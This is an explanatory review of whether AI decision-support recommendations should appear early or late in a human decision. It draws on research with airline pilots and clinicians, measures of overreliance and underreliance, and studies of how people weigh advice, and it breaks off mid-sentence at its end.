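# When an AI recommendation should appear in a decision: the case for showing it late

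## Where in a decision advice can appear, and how reliance on it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. A radiologist may see a program's diagnosis beside a scan, and a pilot may see a suggested airport beside a weather map. A recommendation, or advice, is the system's proposed answer to the whole decision, as distinct from facts or hints that help a person reach one. The system's designer has to choose when to show it. Early advice appears with the case, before the person has formed a view, while late advice appears after the person has done most of the reasoning.

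Researchers disagree about whether an AI recommendation should appear early or late in a decision. Some argue that an early answer turns the decision maker into a reviewer of the machine's work. Others reply that people ignore advice that reaches them late, and that waiting takes time and makes poor use of a system that is often right. Both sides cite experiments, but interpreting these requires knowing where in the decision the advice appeared and what the experimenters counted as relying on it.

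### A decision as a sequence

Airlines have written down the steps of a decision more explicitly than most professions. In autumn 1992 Lufthansa set up a working group with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to make knowledge about crew cooperation teachable. Hans-Jürgen Hörmann of DLR handled judgement and decision-making. *FOR-DEC* (Hörmann, 1994) presented the resulting model, whose name is a memory aid for its six steps. *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (Soll, Proske et al., 2016) gives the question for each step. The right-hand column applies the steps to a flight on which a passenger falls seriously ill and the crew may have to land somewhere other than planned, which pilots call a diversion.

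| Step | Question | On this flight |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What's the matter? | The patient's condition, position, fuel, weather |
| Options | What kind of possibilities do we have? | The airports within reach |
| Risks and benefits | What pleads for what? | A wet runway at one airport, a distant hospital at another |
| Decision | What are we going to do? | Divert to one of them |
| Execution | Who does what, when, and how? | One pilot flies, the other arranges the landing |
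| Check | Is everything still ok? | The weather ahead, the fuel, the patient |

The working group put the hyphen in FOR-DEC to make pilots stop before deciding and ask whether they had missed anything essential. It separates the thinking (FOR) from the carrying out (DEC). Luxair, the Luxembourg airline, later replaced the hyphen with a small "e" for experience, which prompts the crew to ask whether they have seen such a situation before. According to Soll and colleagues, the letter comes after FOR so that past solutions do not influence how the crew gathers and weighs facts. The case for showing AI advice late uses the same reasoning, with the machine's recommendation in place of the pilots' memory.

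Even an experienced crew can have an accident if it skips the first half of the decision process. On a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hannover in July 2000, the landing gear would not retract, which sharply raised fuel consumption. The crew decided to divert to Vienna and kept to that plan even after the copilot's calculations showed less fuel than expected. The engines stopped and the aircraft came down 600 metres short of the runway. The accident report listed the failure to develop alternative strategies as one of the causes.

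FOR-DEC describes how crews should decide, but they don't always decide that way. Soll and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether any such procedure improves decisions in daily flying. Experienced pilots told them that crews sometimes run through FOR-DEC to justify a choice they have already made. All 14 pilots in their small survey had used it successfully, but ten wanted a shorter version for urgent situations. Crews don't need to list the options when there is a fire on board and an airport close by. The procedure suits complex cases that have no ready-made answer and allow time to think, which are also the cases where the timing of advice can matter.

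### Where advice can enter

On this sequence a designer can place a recommendation at five points.

- With the case. The suggested airport is on the screen when the crew starts on the facts. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the name AI-first for this workflow; other papers call it one-step or concurrent.
- On request. The crew can call up the suggestion at any step, or never. The same button may therefore deliver early advice to one crew and late advice to another.
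- After a provisional answer. The crew works through FOR unaided and enters an airport, then sees the system's choice, and then confirms or changes its own. This is the two-step procedure, also known as human-first.
- Only on disagreement. The crew enters an airport, and the system shows its recommendation only if it differs. A crew that knows the rule can read the absence of a message as agreement.
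- As a final check. The crew has made its decision, and the system compares that decision with its own result before or during execution. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, includes such a cross-check among the design ideas that came from pilots.

People answer before seeing the advice whether it follows a provisional answer or comes as a final check. But someone who enters a provisional answer knows they will look at it again, while a crew at the final check considers the matter settled and needs a reason to reopen it.

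Some designs instead delay the recommendation by a few seconds. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) lists delay, along with advice on request and the required first answer, as a form of cognitive forcing, the general term for features that make people think before they can use advice. Delay is the least strict form, because the designer can't know whether the person used the time to consider the facts or just waited.

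### Two meanings of "late"

In the literature, "late" advice can mean two arrangements. In the first, the person works without help and records an answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the second, the AI helps from the beginning with the steps that lead to a decision, and any recommendation comes toward the end. Zhang calls the second arrangement process-oriented support and argues for it, partly because requiring people to answer first leaves them to do the hardest part of the work without help.

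Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built an early-advice system and a process-oriented one for flight diversions and compared them in an experiment with 32 professional pilots. In the early-advice version, pilots select the type of emergency, and the system goes straight to ranking the surrounding airports and marks up to three of them. The process-oriented version gives hints throughout normal flight, flagging constraints such as a wet runway, but doesn't recommend an airport. A third version combines the two, giving hints in normal flight and recommendations once an emergency begins.

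Whether the combined version counts as late advice depends on when the decision started. The recommendation comes as soon as the passenger falls ill, but near the end of a process that began when the crew started watching possible airports. Zhang and colleagues date the decision from that earlier point, because pilots maintain a plan B throughout a flight and have done much of the reasoning before anything goes wrong. That is a fair description of flying, but it would not hold for a doctor who opens an unfamiliar patient's file and finds a diagnosis on the first page.

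An experiment on one kind of late advice is therefore weak evidence about the other. If people who answer alone and then see a recommendation tend to ignore it, the cause may be that they have committed to an answer in writing, which a process-oriented system need not require. If pilots do well with hints followed by a recommendation, the hints may be the reason. Either kind might help for reasons that include anchoring (the pull of a value seen first) and forward reasoning (working from the facts to an answer), but these reasons apply to the two kinds in different degrees.

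### Counting reliance

Most measures of reliance come from research on how people use advice from other people. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace them to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives a proposal from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In the newer studies, the AI is the advisor.

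The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers usually report each as a rate. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, among those where their first answer differed from it.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

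weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a person first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45, the estimate has moved 5 of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person did not move, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted the advice. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the estimate, not whether that influence improved it. If the true figure is 42, the person in the example would have done better to move less.

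Reliance can be measured in more detail when decisions are yes-or-no. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a person accepts 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Agreement is 82%. Overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, is 60% (12 of 20), and underreliance, the share of right recommendations rejected, is 12.5% (10 of 80). Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives a right decision. The person therefore corrects eight of the AI's errors but introduces ten new ones, and gets 78 cases right, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

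In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. This means they followed about 61% of the wrong advice (overreliance) and overrode about 28% of the right advice (underreliance). They relied on the AI appropriately, by following right advice or overriding wrong advice, in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always following it.

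### What a recorded first answer adds

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that measuring agreement does not distinguish a person who follows the AI from one who would have given the same answer anyway. Recording the person's answer before they see the advice does. Suppose the person in the example had recorded a first answer to each case, and 70 of these answers matched the AI's, 62 of them right and 8 wrong. In the other 30 cases, the AI was right 18 times and the person 12 times. The person then switched to the AI's answer in 12 of those 30 cases, eight times to a right answer and four times to a wrong one, and kept every first answer that matched the AI's. The final decisions are the same as in the first version, but the switches can now be counted too.

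| Measure | Count | Result | Needs a first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 82 of 100 | 82% | No |
| Final accuracy | 78 of 100 | 78% | No |
| Overreliance, all wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 60% | No |
| Underreliance, all right advice | 10 of 80 | 12.5% | No |
| Switch rate | 12 of 30 | 40% | Yes |
| Overreliance, disagreements only | 4 of 12 | 33% | Yes |
| Underreliance, disagreements only | 10 of 18 | 56% | Yes |

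The same set of decisions thus yields overreliance of 60% or 33%, and underreliance of 12.5% or 56%, depending on how cases are counted. Both methods are in use. Spillner and colleagues count every acceptance of wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "overreliance" only when a person gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice, on the ground that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. Overreliance of 60% in one paper and 33% in another therefore doesn't by itself show which design is safer.

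Rates of agreement and switching can also differ widely in real data. Spillner and colleagues had about 300 people judge whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants accepted the AI's suggestion in 73% of cases overall, but much of the time they simply held the same opinion as the AI. Those who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion changed their minds in only 35% of the cases where it contradicted them.

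Researchers can calculate the switch rate and the weight of advice only when the person has answered before seeing the advice. If the person who settled on 45 had seen the 60 from the start, the experimenter would have no initial answer from which to measure a change. Measuring switching therefore requires a two-step procedure, which is itself one of the designs under dispute. A direct comparison of early and late advice must instead use the measures in the first four rows of the table.

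Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty had participants answer before seeing the advice, and only four showed the advice with the case; a few did both. Most of their findings on reliance therefore describe people who had already committed to an answer. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people.

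The missing first answer also affects how overreliance can be interpreted. Zhang treats overreliance as the more serious fault because it means that the AI has changed a decision for the worse. In the example, this is true of four of the twelve accepted errors. In the other eight, the person was already wrong before seeing the advice, which merely failed to help. When the advice appears early, the experimenter can't tell these two groups apart.

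### When following wrong advice is reasonable

All these rates judge reliance by how each case turned out. Zhang reports an objection by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld that following a system that is nearly always right can be a sound strategy even when it errs. Outcomes can also depend partly on luck. Two loan applicants may have identical profiles and receive identical recommendations, yet one repays and the other defaults. An outcome-based measure would count accepting the recommendation as appropriate reliance for one applicant and overreliance for the other. Fok and Weld propose a strategy-based definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that decision. Zhang accepts the criticism but keeps the outcome-based definition, because it is often unclear how an experimenter would establish that expectation in a given case. To reduce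 the problem, Zhang tries to choose tasks with fixed answers.

In the worked example, the person's first answers are 74% correct and the AI's are 80% correct. Someone who knew only those two figures would do best to accept every recommendation, which would give a score of 80% and an overreliance rate of 100%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams of people and AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, yet the usual analysis attributes most of the loss to accepting wrong advice. In the example, too, 12 of the 22 final errors come from accepting the AI's mistakes.

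Their remedy is to measure how much people rely on the AI separately from how well they choose when to rely on it. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. In the example, that is the switch rate, 40%. They then ask what an ideally rational decision maker with the same information would achieve. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose this decision maker could always tell who was right. Such a decision maker would follow the AI in 18 of the 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 60%, and make 92 correct decisions. If limited to following the AI 12 times, as the person did, the ideal decision maker would make 86. The person made 78, which is 14 short of 92. Relying too little accounts for 6 of those, and switching in the wrong cases accounts for the other 8. By this definition, the person underrelies on the AI,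 even with an "overreliance" rate of 60%.

A change in how often people follow an AI is easily mistaken for an improvement in their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with a bare recommendation to 66.9% when participants also saw its components and an explanation. Participants' ability to tell good advice from bad did not differ between the conditions, but how often they followed the AI did. Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more often was enough to raise the score. Changing when advice appears can also make people follow it more or less often without improving their judgment, so a fall in overreliance means little unless the study also reports how often people followed correct advice.

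The framework of Guo and colleagues also needs the person's own answer, so it has the same difficulty with early advice. In their example experiment, participants judge all 20 cases alone before seeing any recommendation. Researchers studying advice shown at once can have a separate group work unaided and use its average as a substitute. They can then learn how often similar people would have agreed with the AI anyway, but not which acceptances of its advice were changes of mind.

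## The case for late advice: reach a view before seeing an answer

Zhang argues that an AI recommendation can help in high-stakes decisions, but that it should come toward the end of the process, to confirm or challenge a view the person already holds. Most decision-support systems instead go straight from the data to an answer and leave the person to accept or overrule it. Zhang calls this design recommendation-centric. The argument grew out of several years of research, much of it with airline pilots.

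### From forward reasoning to process-oriented support

The case for late advice began with a doubt that explaining how an AI reached its answer would help people catch its mistakes. Many researchers hoped it would, but Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, thought this overlooked a human limitation. People who only supervise a machine that usually works struggle to notice when it goes wrong, however motivated they are. Automation specialists call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it still applies to people who read explanations because they are only supervising.

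They proposed looking instead at whether people reason forward or backward, a distinction that Wang and colleagues had already drawn in work with clinicians. A pilot reasoning forward starts with the fuel, weather and runways and works toward an airport, while one reasoning backward starts with the airport on the screen and checks it against the data. An automatic recommendation doesn't spare a person the decision if they remain responsible for the outcome, because they still have to reconstruct an answer they had no part in producing.

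Zhang and colleagues wanted designs in which users can notice AI errors, can correct them, and don't depend on every output being right. Explanations help only with noticing errors. One of their examples, a cancer assessment tool, makes errors matter less. It directs pathologists to regions of a huge tissue image that may contain a tumour and leaves the diagnosis to them. Its makers tuned it to miss as few tumours as possible, so its usual mistake is to direct a pathologist to a healthy region, which takes only a moment to check. The 2021 paper doesn't rule out backward reasoning, since clinicians want to see a system's reasons when its answer surprises them.

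In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, published in 2023, Zhang, Storath and colleagues discussed two clickable mock-ups of a diversion system with eight professional pilots, using the case of a passenger's heart attack. As in the later 32-pilot experiment, one mock-up ranked airports and the other only flagged possible trouble. The ranking appeared after the pilot had set criteria such as flying time or distance to a hospital.

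The pilots said they would never trust the system blindly, yet they did not want to check its recommendations case by case in an emergency. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports on the first three interviews. One pilot, asked about the worry that the system might have missed or miscalculated something, said he would rather do without a system than use it with that worry, because checking it would take more of his attention than making the decision himself.

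The researchers reconciled the two answers through the idea of appropriation, which means that people use a tool for whatever they need at the moment. A pilot who is wondering about the runway at Frankfurt can use a flag on that runway. A ranking helps with a larger question, which the pilot may not have reached yet. The interviews also made the moment of decision look less important. One pilot recalled an incident at Nice in which the crew carried out a plan they already had, without consulting anything. The same pilot had diverted four or five times in twelve years and doubted that crews would take to a system they used only for diversions. Interviews with eight people about mock-ups can show what pilots want from a system, but not whether they would make better decisions with it.

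Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023) concluded that designers should offer help in increments instead of finished results. In 2024, after the experiment with 32 pilots, Zhang and colleagues described process-oriented support in full. Designers first find out what makes a decision hard, then have the AI help with that. For pilots, the main difficulty is combining information from many sources. Doctors who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, want to know which laboratory tests to order and when.

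Users also need to control the system and see clearly what it is calculating. Pilots wanted to change the criteria, pin or hide airports, and fill in their own column for matters the system doesn't cover. Seventeen of the 32 asked practical questions about the calculations, such as whether the time to an airport includes the approach or whether the fuel figure includes the final reserve. Three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport.

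The recommendation comes last and is optional. It might appear after pilots have set their criteria, or as a cross-check after they have chosen. Four arguments support showing it late, but they don't all lead to the same design.

### The first answer as an anchor

Suppose a flight's destination closes and five other airports are usable. A pilot who reasons from the facts to a choice compares all five and picks the best. A pilot who first sees the system recommend one of them is likely to check only whether anything rules it out, which is easier. Four of the five might pass that check, so the pilot can accept the third-best airport without misreading any facts.

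Numerical advice can have the same effect. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk at 20% sees the system's figure of 60%, looks first for symptoms that fit a high risk, and settles on 45%. In both cases the first answer becomes an anchor, changing which facts the person looks for and how much evidence they need to move away from it.

The pull towards the AI's recommendation is welcome when the recommendation is right, but does harm when it is wrong in a case the person would have got right alone. The case for late advice therefore depends on how often that happens. Fear of blame may strengthen the pull. One pilot told Storath and colleagues that if a flight went badly, a screenshot from an officially certified system would be a defence in court. Showing the recommendation late doesn't remove that incentive.

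Zhang's experiments suggest that people rely on AI less appropriately when decisions are hard. In one, 200 participants decided people's professions from short biographies with an AI's help, and their reliance became less appropriate as the cases got harder. Explanations reduced overreliance in easy cases but tended to increase it in the hardest ones. Difficulty had the same effect on reliance in another experiment, where 34 participants classified images while electrodes measured their mental workload. Overreliance also grew with familiarity as 47 participants worked through 50 biographies, even among those who did five at a time with breaks of at least an hour.

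These experiments varied explanations and schedules, and none compared early with late advice. They show that people who have little idea of the answer rely on the one they are shown. Asking them to guess first doesn't give them a better idea, and they may drop the guess as soon as the AI disagrees.

### The work of checking

A recommendation also adds work, because the pilot has to judge the system's airport as well as find one. That means working out which factors the system used and how it weighted them. Zhang cites research on clinicians by Eleanor Burgess and colleagues, who called this kind of checking a "research task". More complex decisions need more checking, often when the person has the least attention to spare.

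People can avoid the work of checking a recommendation by accepting it as is, but this risks overreliance. Late advice safely avoids some of that work, because a recommendation that matches the person's own view needs little further thought. If the recommendation differs, the person still needs to review it, but can compare it with their own reasons. How much checking they avoid therefore depends on how often they agree with the system. However, they must first work through every case themselves, which takes considerable effort if the system gives no help until the end.

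### What the system leaves out

A system can weigh only the factors that its designers gave it. The three pilots in the 2022 report pointed out that the mock-ups left out how the passengers were feeling, whether the crew knew the airport, what medical equipment the airport had, and what a diversion would cost the airline. One pilot had once decided against a second approach in bad weather partly because the passengers were already unwell.

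Someone who starts from the situation may think of such things unprompted. Someone who starts from the recommendation tends to check it against the data on the screen, where it will look good because the system used those data to choose it. Even a careful check of this kind can't reveal a factor that the system lacks, and pilots may not look for one. Storath and colleagues asked pilots what they would do if the top-rated airport lay in a no-fly zone unknown to the AI. One replied that a system with so much influence on the decision would have to recognise such things reliably.

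In the 32-pilot experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested this risk with a scenario in which the system did not account for heavy traffic at the airport it favoured. Pilots who saw only recommendations were the most likely to overlook the traffic. But hints can also narrow attention. Some pilots who received no recommendation in that scenario were still drawn away from airports marked red for a slightly wet runway, although they considered the runway safe. Holding back the recommendation does not widen people's attention if the system already highlights certain information.

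### What a second opinion is worth

One of the 32 pilots compared late advice to the way a captain should consult a first officer. If the captain starts by naming a favourite airport, the first officer will probably agree. The captain should therefore ask an open question and let the first officer answer first, "so that there is redundancy" and a chance to catch mistakes. With an AI, the decision maker's view is the one that needs protecting, because seeing a ranking of airports may change the captain's mind, while the captain's opinion has no effect on a program that ranks them by fixed criteria.

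A simple calculation shows how much this protection could help. Suppose every decision has two possible answers, the person alone is right in 80% of cases, the AI is right in 85%, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases, so someone who could settle every disagreement correctly would be right in the other 97%.

Now suppose the person sees the advice first and accepts it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. In 12% of all cases (0.80 × 0.15), the AI is wrong and the person would have been right alone. They now get half of these wrong, so both are wrong in 9% of cases and the ceiling falls to 91%.

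| Share of all cases | Independent views | After early advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 76.5% |
| Only the person right | 12% | 6% |
| Only the AI right | 17% | 8.5% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 9% |
| Accuracy if the person settles every disagreement correctly | 97% | 91% |
| Accuracy if the person settles 70% of them correctly | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy if the person settles 50% of them correctly | 82.5% | 83.8% |

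Early advice also persuades the person in half of the cases where only the AI was right, so the accuracy of the person's own view rises from 80% to 82.5%. But that view adds less to the AI's, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence that they are right. Independent views that agree are right about 96% of the time (68 of 71), compared with about 89% after early advice (76.5 of 85.5).

Nobody settles disagreements perfectly, and the last two rows of the table show how much the results depend on how often a person picks the right side. Someone who does so 70% of the time does better with independent views, but someone who does so only half the time does better with early advice, and would do better still by always following the AI, which is right 85% of the time. Late advice is worth the trouble in this example only if the person picks the right side in more than about 59% of the independent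 disagreements, which is the share in which the AI is right (17 of 29).

Real errors are also correlated, because a blurred scan or an unusual patient can mislead both the doctor and the software, and the more their errors overlap, the less late advice can help. Suppose both are wrong in 9% of cases even when they work separately. Even perfect arbitration between them would then be right in only 91% of cases. If early advice again makes the person lose half of the cases in which only they were right, that ceiling falls to 88%, a loss of three points instead of six.

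### How patients see it

The people affected by a decision may also care when the AI's advice came into it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In the first of two experiments, 489 participants read about a doctor who used either no AI, software that highlighted features in images of the retina, or software that also suggested a diagnosis. Average trust in the medical decisions, on a seven-point scale, was lowest when the software suggested a diagnosis, at 5.00, compared with 5.37 with highlighting alone and 5.28 with no AI. Some participants wrote that the doctor should state or record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

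The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested that idea. Average trust was 4.87 when the doctor looked at the AI's diagnosis together with the images, and 5.35 when the doctor made an assessment first. A doctor without AI scored 5.17, not significantly different from the late-advice figure. Timing made almost no difference to trust when the software only highlighted features (5.51 and 5.54). Timing also did not significantly change how willing participants were to follow the doctor's advice.

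In their written comments, participants reasoned much as the captain did, seeing two independent assessments as safer than one that the AI had already influenced. Their ratings are evidence about trust, however, not about whether late advice leads to better diagnoses. The stories didn't reveal what the AI had found or whether the doctor agreed with it. In the late-advice versions, the doctor also told the patient the first assessment before turning to the AI, and one participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A doctor who silently forms a view might not earn the same trust. Participants were about 25 on average, much younger than most people with some of the eye diseases in the stories.

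Reading a scan unaided first may also protect doctors from blame. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mock malpractice study in which lay people judged a doctor who had disagreed with correct AI advice. The participants judged the doctor more harshly if the doctor had read the scan only once, with the advice in view, than if the doctor had also read it before seeing the advice.

### Other ways to reason forward

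The arguments about anchoring, checking and attention support forward reasoning, and a late recommendation is only one way to get it. A system can ask pilots to set their criteria before it ranks anything. It can also mark which airports are suitable without choosing among them, as some pilots suggested. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people explained their own reasoning for an investment decision, and the AI based its feedback on that. Cognitive forcing is another way, though Zhang and colleagues point out that it leaves people to reason without help.

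The two-step procedure protects independence best, because the person works unaided and records an answer before seeing the AI's. An AI that helps from the start reduces the burden of checking, because its final recommendation contains few surprises. But a pilot who has spent the flight looking at the system's highlights no longer has a fully independent view. If the highlights and the recommendation rest on the same faulty weather report, they will match and both be wrong. A designer who chooses process-oriented support therefore gives up some of the redundancy that the captain was trying to keep.

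Some decisions may not need either arrangement. Zhang allows that an early recommendation may work well for easy decisions, where people often know the answer themselves and can use the AI as an occasional second opinion. Zhang also acknowledges having a very positive view of human expertise. That view may be justified for airline pilots, but by the calculation above, there is less reason to delay advice for people who can rarely tell when the AI is wrong.

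Looking back on this research, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) warned in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that early recommendations may act as a strong anchor, but that help can also come "too late", when people have settled on a plan and find it hard to accommodate suggestions that don't fit. A person's own first answer can therefore anchor them much as the machine's would have. The paper suggests offering support when the person has a rough idea of what to do but is still identifying the pros and cons. In FOR-DEC, that would be the risks and benefits step, before the crew has decided.

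## The case for early advice: people discount what arrives after they have decided

The main argument for showing advice early is that people hold on to answers they have worked out for themselves. A recommendation shown afterwards may protect their independence but go unused. The best evidence for this comes from psychologists' studies of advice between people, done long before the current work on AI.

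### How much weight people give to advice

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, a habit they called egocentric discounting. They also found that people judge an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) measured how much people discount advice that arrives after they have made their own estimate. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and another student's beside it, and could revise their answer. A computer picked the other estimate at random from a pool of 50, and the students earned a bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. On the weight-of-advice scale, where 0.5 means giving both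 estimates equal weight, the students averaged 0.27. Only two of the 30 averaged 0.5 or more.

Yaniv's sample question shows how discounting advice can make an estimate less accurate. A student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an adviser guesses 1830. The canal opened in 1869. Moving 27% of the way toward the adviser's guess gives 1885, while averaging the two guesses gives 1867 or 1868. Averaging does especially well here because the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, but averaging equally good guesses helps in general, since some of their errors cancel out. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, likewise conclude from research on advice that people would make more accurate estimates if they gave advice more weight.

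Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, and they did. People also discounted advice more the further it was from their first estimate. Someone who thinks a town is 10 miles away may adjust their estimate on hearing 15, but on hearing 80 will wonder which estimate is wrong.

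Both findings are a problem for late advice, whose advocates want the AI to catch experts' serious errors. Experts may be especially hard to persuade. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal JAMA, aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert decision makers.

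Advocates of late advice can reply that discounting is correct when the adviser is worse. *Context of advice* makes a related point about the experiments: the right weight depends on how accurate the two parties are, so the same weight can be sensible in one study and a mistake in another. If the person's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither consistently guesses too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate estimate is

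best weight of advice = (person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (adviser's error)²]

where "error" means the standard deviation of each one's errors. Equal errors give a weight of 0.5. An adviser whose typical error is twice the person's deserves 0.2, and one whose error is half the person's deserves 0.8. The students' 0.27 would have been right if their advisers' errors had been about 1.6 times their own. Their advisers were other students, so they had no reason to assume that. An experienced captain with a mediocre system might have good reason to, but a newcomer with an accurate one would lose a great deal by discounting it as heavily.

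### Advice before an opinion

If a person's own opinion gets in the way of advice, it might help to give the advice before they form one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this in three experiments in which students estimated the calories in various foods. In the first, one group estimated the calories in each food, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. Another group was asked for the calories in foods identified only by labels such as "D", and saw six estimates for each from people who had known what the food was.

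| Experiment | What participants saw | Average error (calories) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The food, then advice after their own estimate | 76.2 |
| 1 | Advice only | 66.0 |
| 2 | The food and advice together | 76.0 |
| 2 | Advice only | 66.1 |
| 3 | The food and advice together | 78.2 |
| 3 | Advice only, then the food | 63.9, then 66.2 |

Students who didn't know the food did better each time, although they felt less confident. In the first experiment, those who had given their own estimate kept it in 52.5% of cases. They had six opinions to draw on, counting their own, but did no better than if they had averaged two picked at random.

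The third experiment comes closest to a practical argument for early advice. Students first made an estimate from the advice alone, then learned what the food was. They changed about 80% of their estimates but were still more accurate than students who had known the food from the start, so their own knowledge did little harm when it came after the advice.

An AI system that shows its recommendation with the case resembles the second experiment, where one group saw the food and the advice together and gave no first estimate. Their average error was 76.0, almost the same as the 76.2 of the students who had answered first. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in different experiments, but it suggests that people favour their own view even when they see advice at once, because they form that view as soon as they read the name of the food.

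The gain came from hiding the case, which a hospital could hardly do. A radiologist who saw only a program's diagnosis, without the scan, could only repeat it, whereas the students had several opinions to combine.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, ran five studies comparing people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who saw it after. Those who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, people who judged first were also more accurate and less influenced by bad advice. Either order was better than no advice. Early advice therefore doesn't reliably prevent discounting, and it can also mislead people.

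### The price of changing one's mind

Changing an answer may be harder than forming one. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) gives several psychological reasons. A doctor who has spent ten minutes on a scan may not want to waste the effort (the sunk cost effect). Evidence against a diagnosis the doctor has just made is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance), and evidence for it is easier to notice (confirmation bias). The paper also cites research by Kirkebøen and others, who found that people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even though reversing improved their results. In the paper's own experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing an AI's findings rarely revised their answers.

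Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that commitment explains egocentric discounting. Their students sat alone at a computer, answered questions about food in which they had no personal stake, and earned money for accuracy. Nobody would have seen them change their minds. In the second experiment, the students weighted the advice unevenly even though they hadn't recorded an answer to be committed to.

Commitment may well matter more in a hospital, where colleagues can see a diagnosis and the doctor's name is on it. A designer could reduce the pressure to stand by a first answer by keeping it private and calling it provisional. The doctor would probably still discount the AI's advice, because they would know their own reasons better than the system's. An AI that explained its answer might narrow that gap, but Yaniv's experiments can't show by how much, because the advisers in them gave only numbers.

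People may have the same difficulty when they choose among fixed options. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people who had first picked one of three alternatives made poorer use of other group members' opinions. A pilot who has just picked one of five airports is in much the same position.

Reluctance to change an answer protects right answers as well as wrong ones. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) notes that doctors often ignore a system's advice, but it also cites research on mammograms in which experienced doctors failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Making doctors more open to advice helps keep them from ignoring it, but may also lead them to accept more incorrect advice.

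### Reopening a finished analysis

Late advice creates extra work even for someone willing to reconsider. Fogliato and colleagues liken it to an interruption. A radiologist who has finished with an image no longer has all the details in mind. If the AI then flags something the radiologist had ruled out, they have to find the spot again, remember why they dismissed it and decide again. Had the flag been there from the start, they could have dealt with it while examining that part of the image. Psychologists who study interruptions have found similar difficulties when people leave a task and come back to it.

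Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the effort of reopening a case may explain why the radiologists who answered first were less satisfied with the AI, and why people disregard late advice. They did not measure that effort, however, and the radiologists who answered first took about as long overall as the others. These radiologists also had a lot to reconsider, because the AI gave a verdict and a confidence score for each of 33 possible findings on every X-ray. A pilot comparing one recommended airport with one already chosen has much less to reconsider.

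Advocates of late advice can add that the drawback arises mainly when the person and the AI disagree. At least one of them is then wrong, so the case probably deserves a second look even if that interrupts the next one.

### What the person could have known

Another argument for early advice is that when an AI is more accurate than the person using it, its recommendation may be the best single piece of evidence available. A person who has to wait for it must first reason without it. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI. Working together improved people's results when they alone did better than the AI, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person to check its work made the results worse than the AI's own. Asking people to form their own view first could increase that loss if it makes them more confident in overruling a more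 accurate AI.

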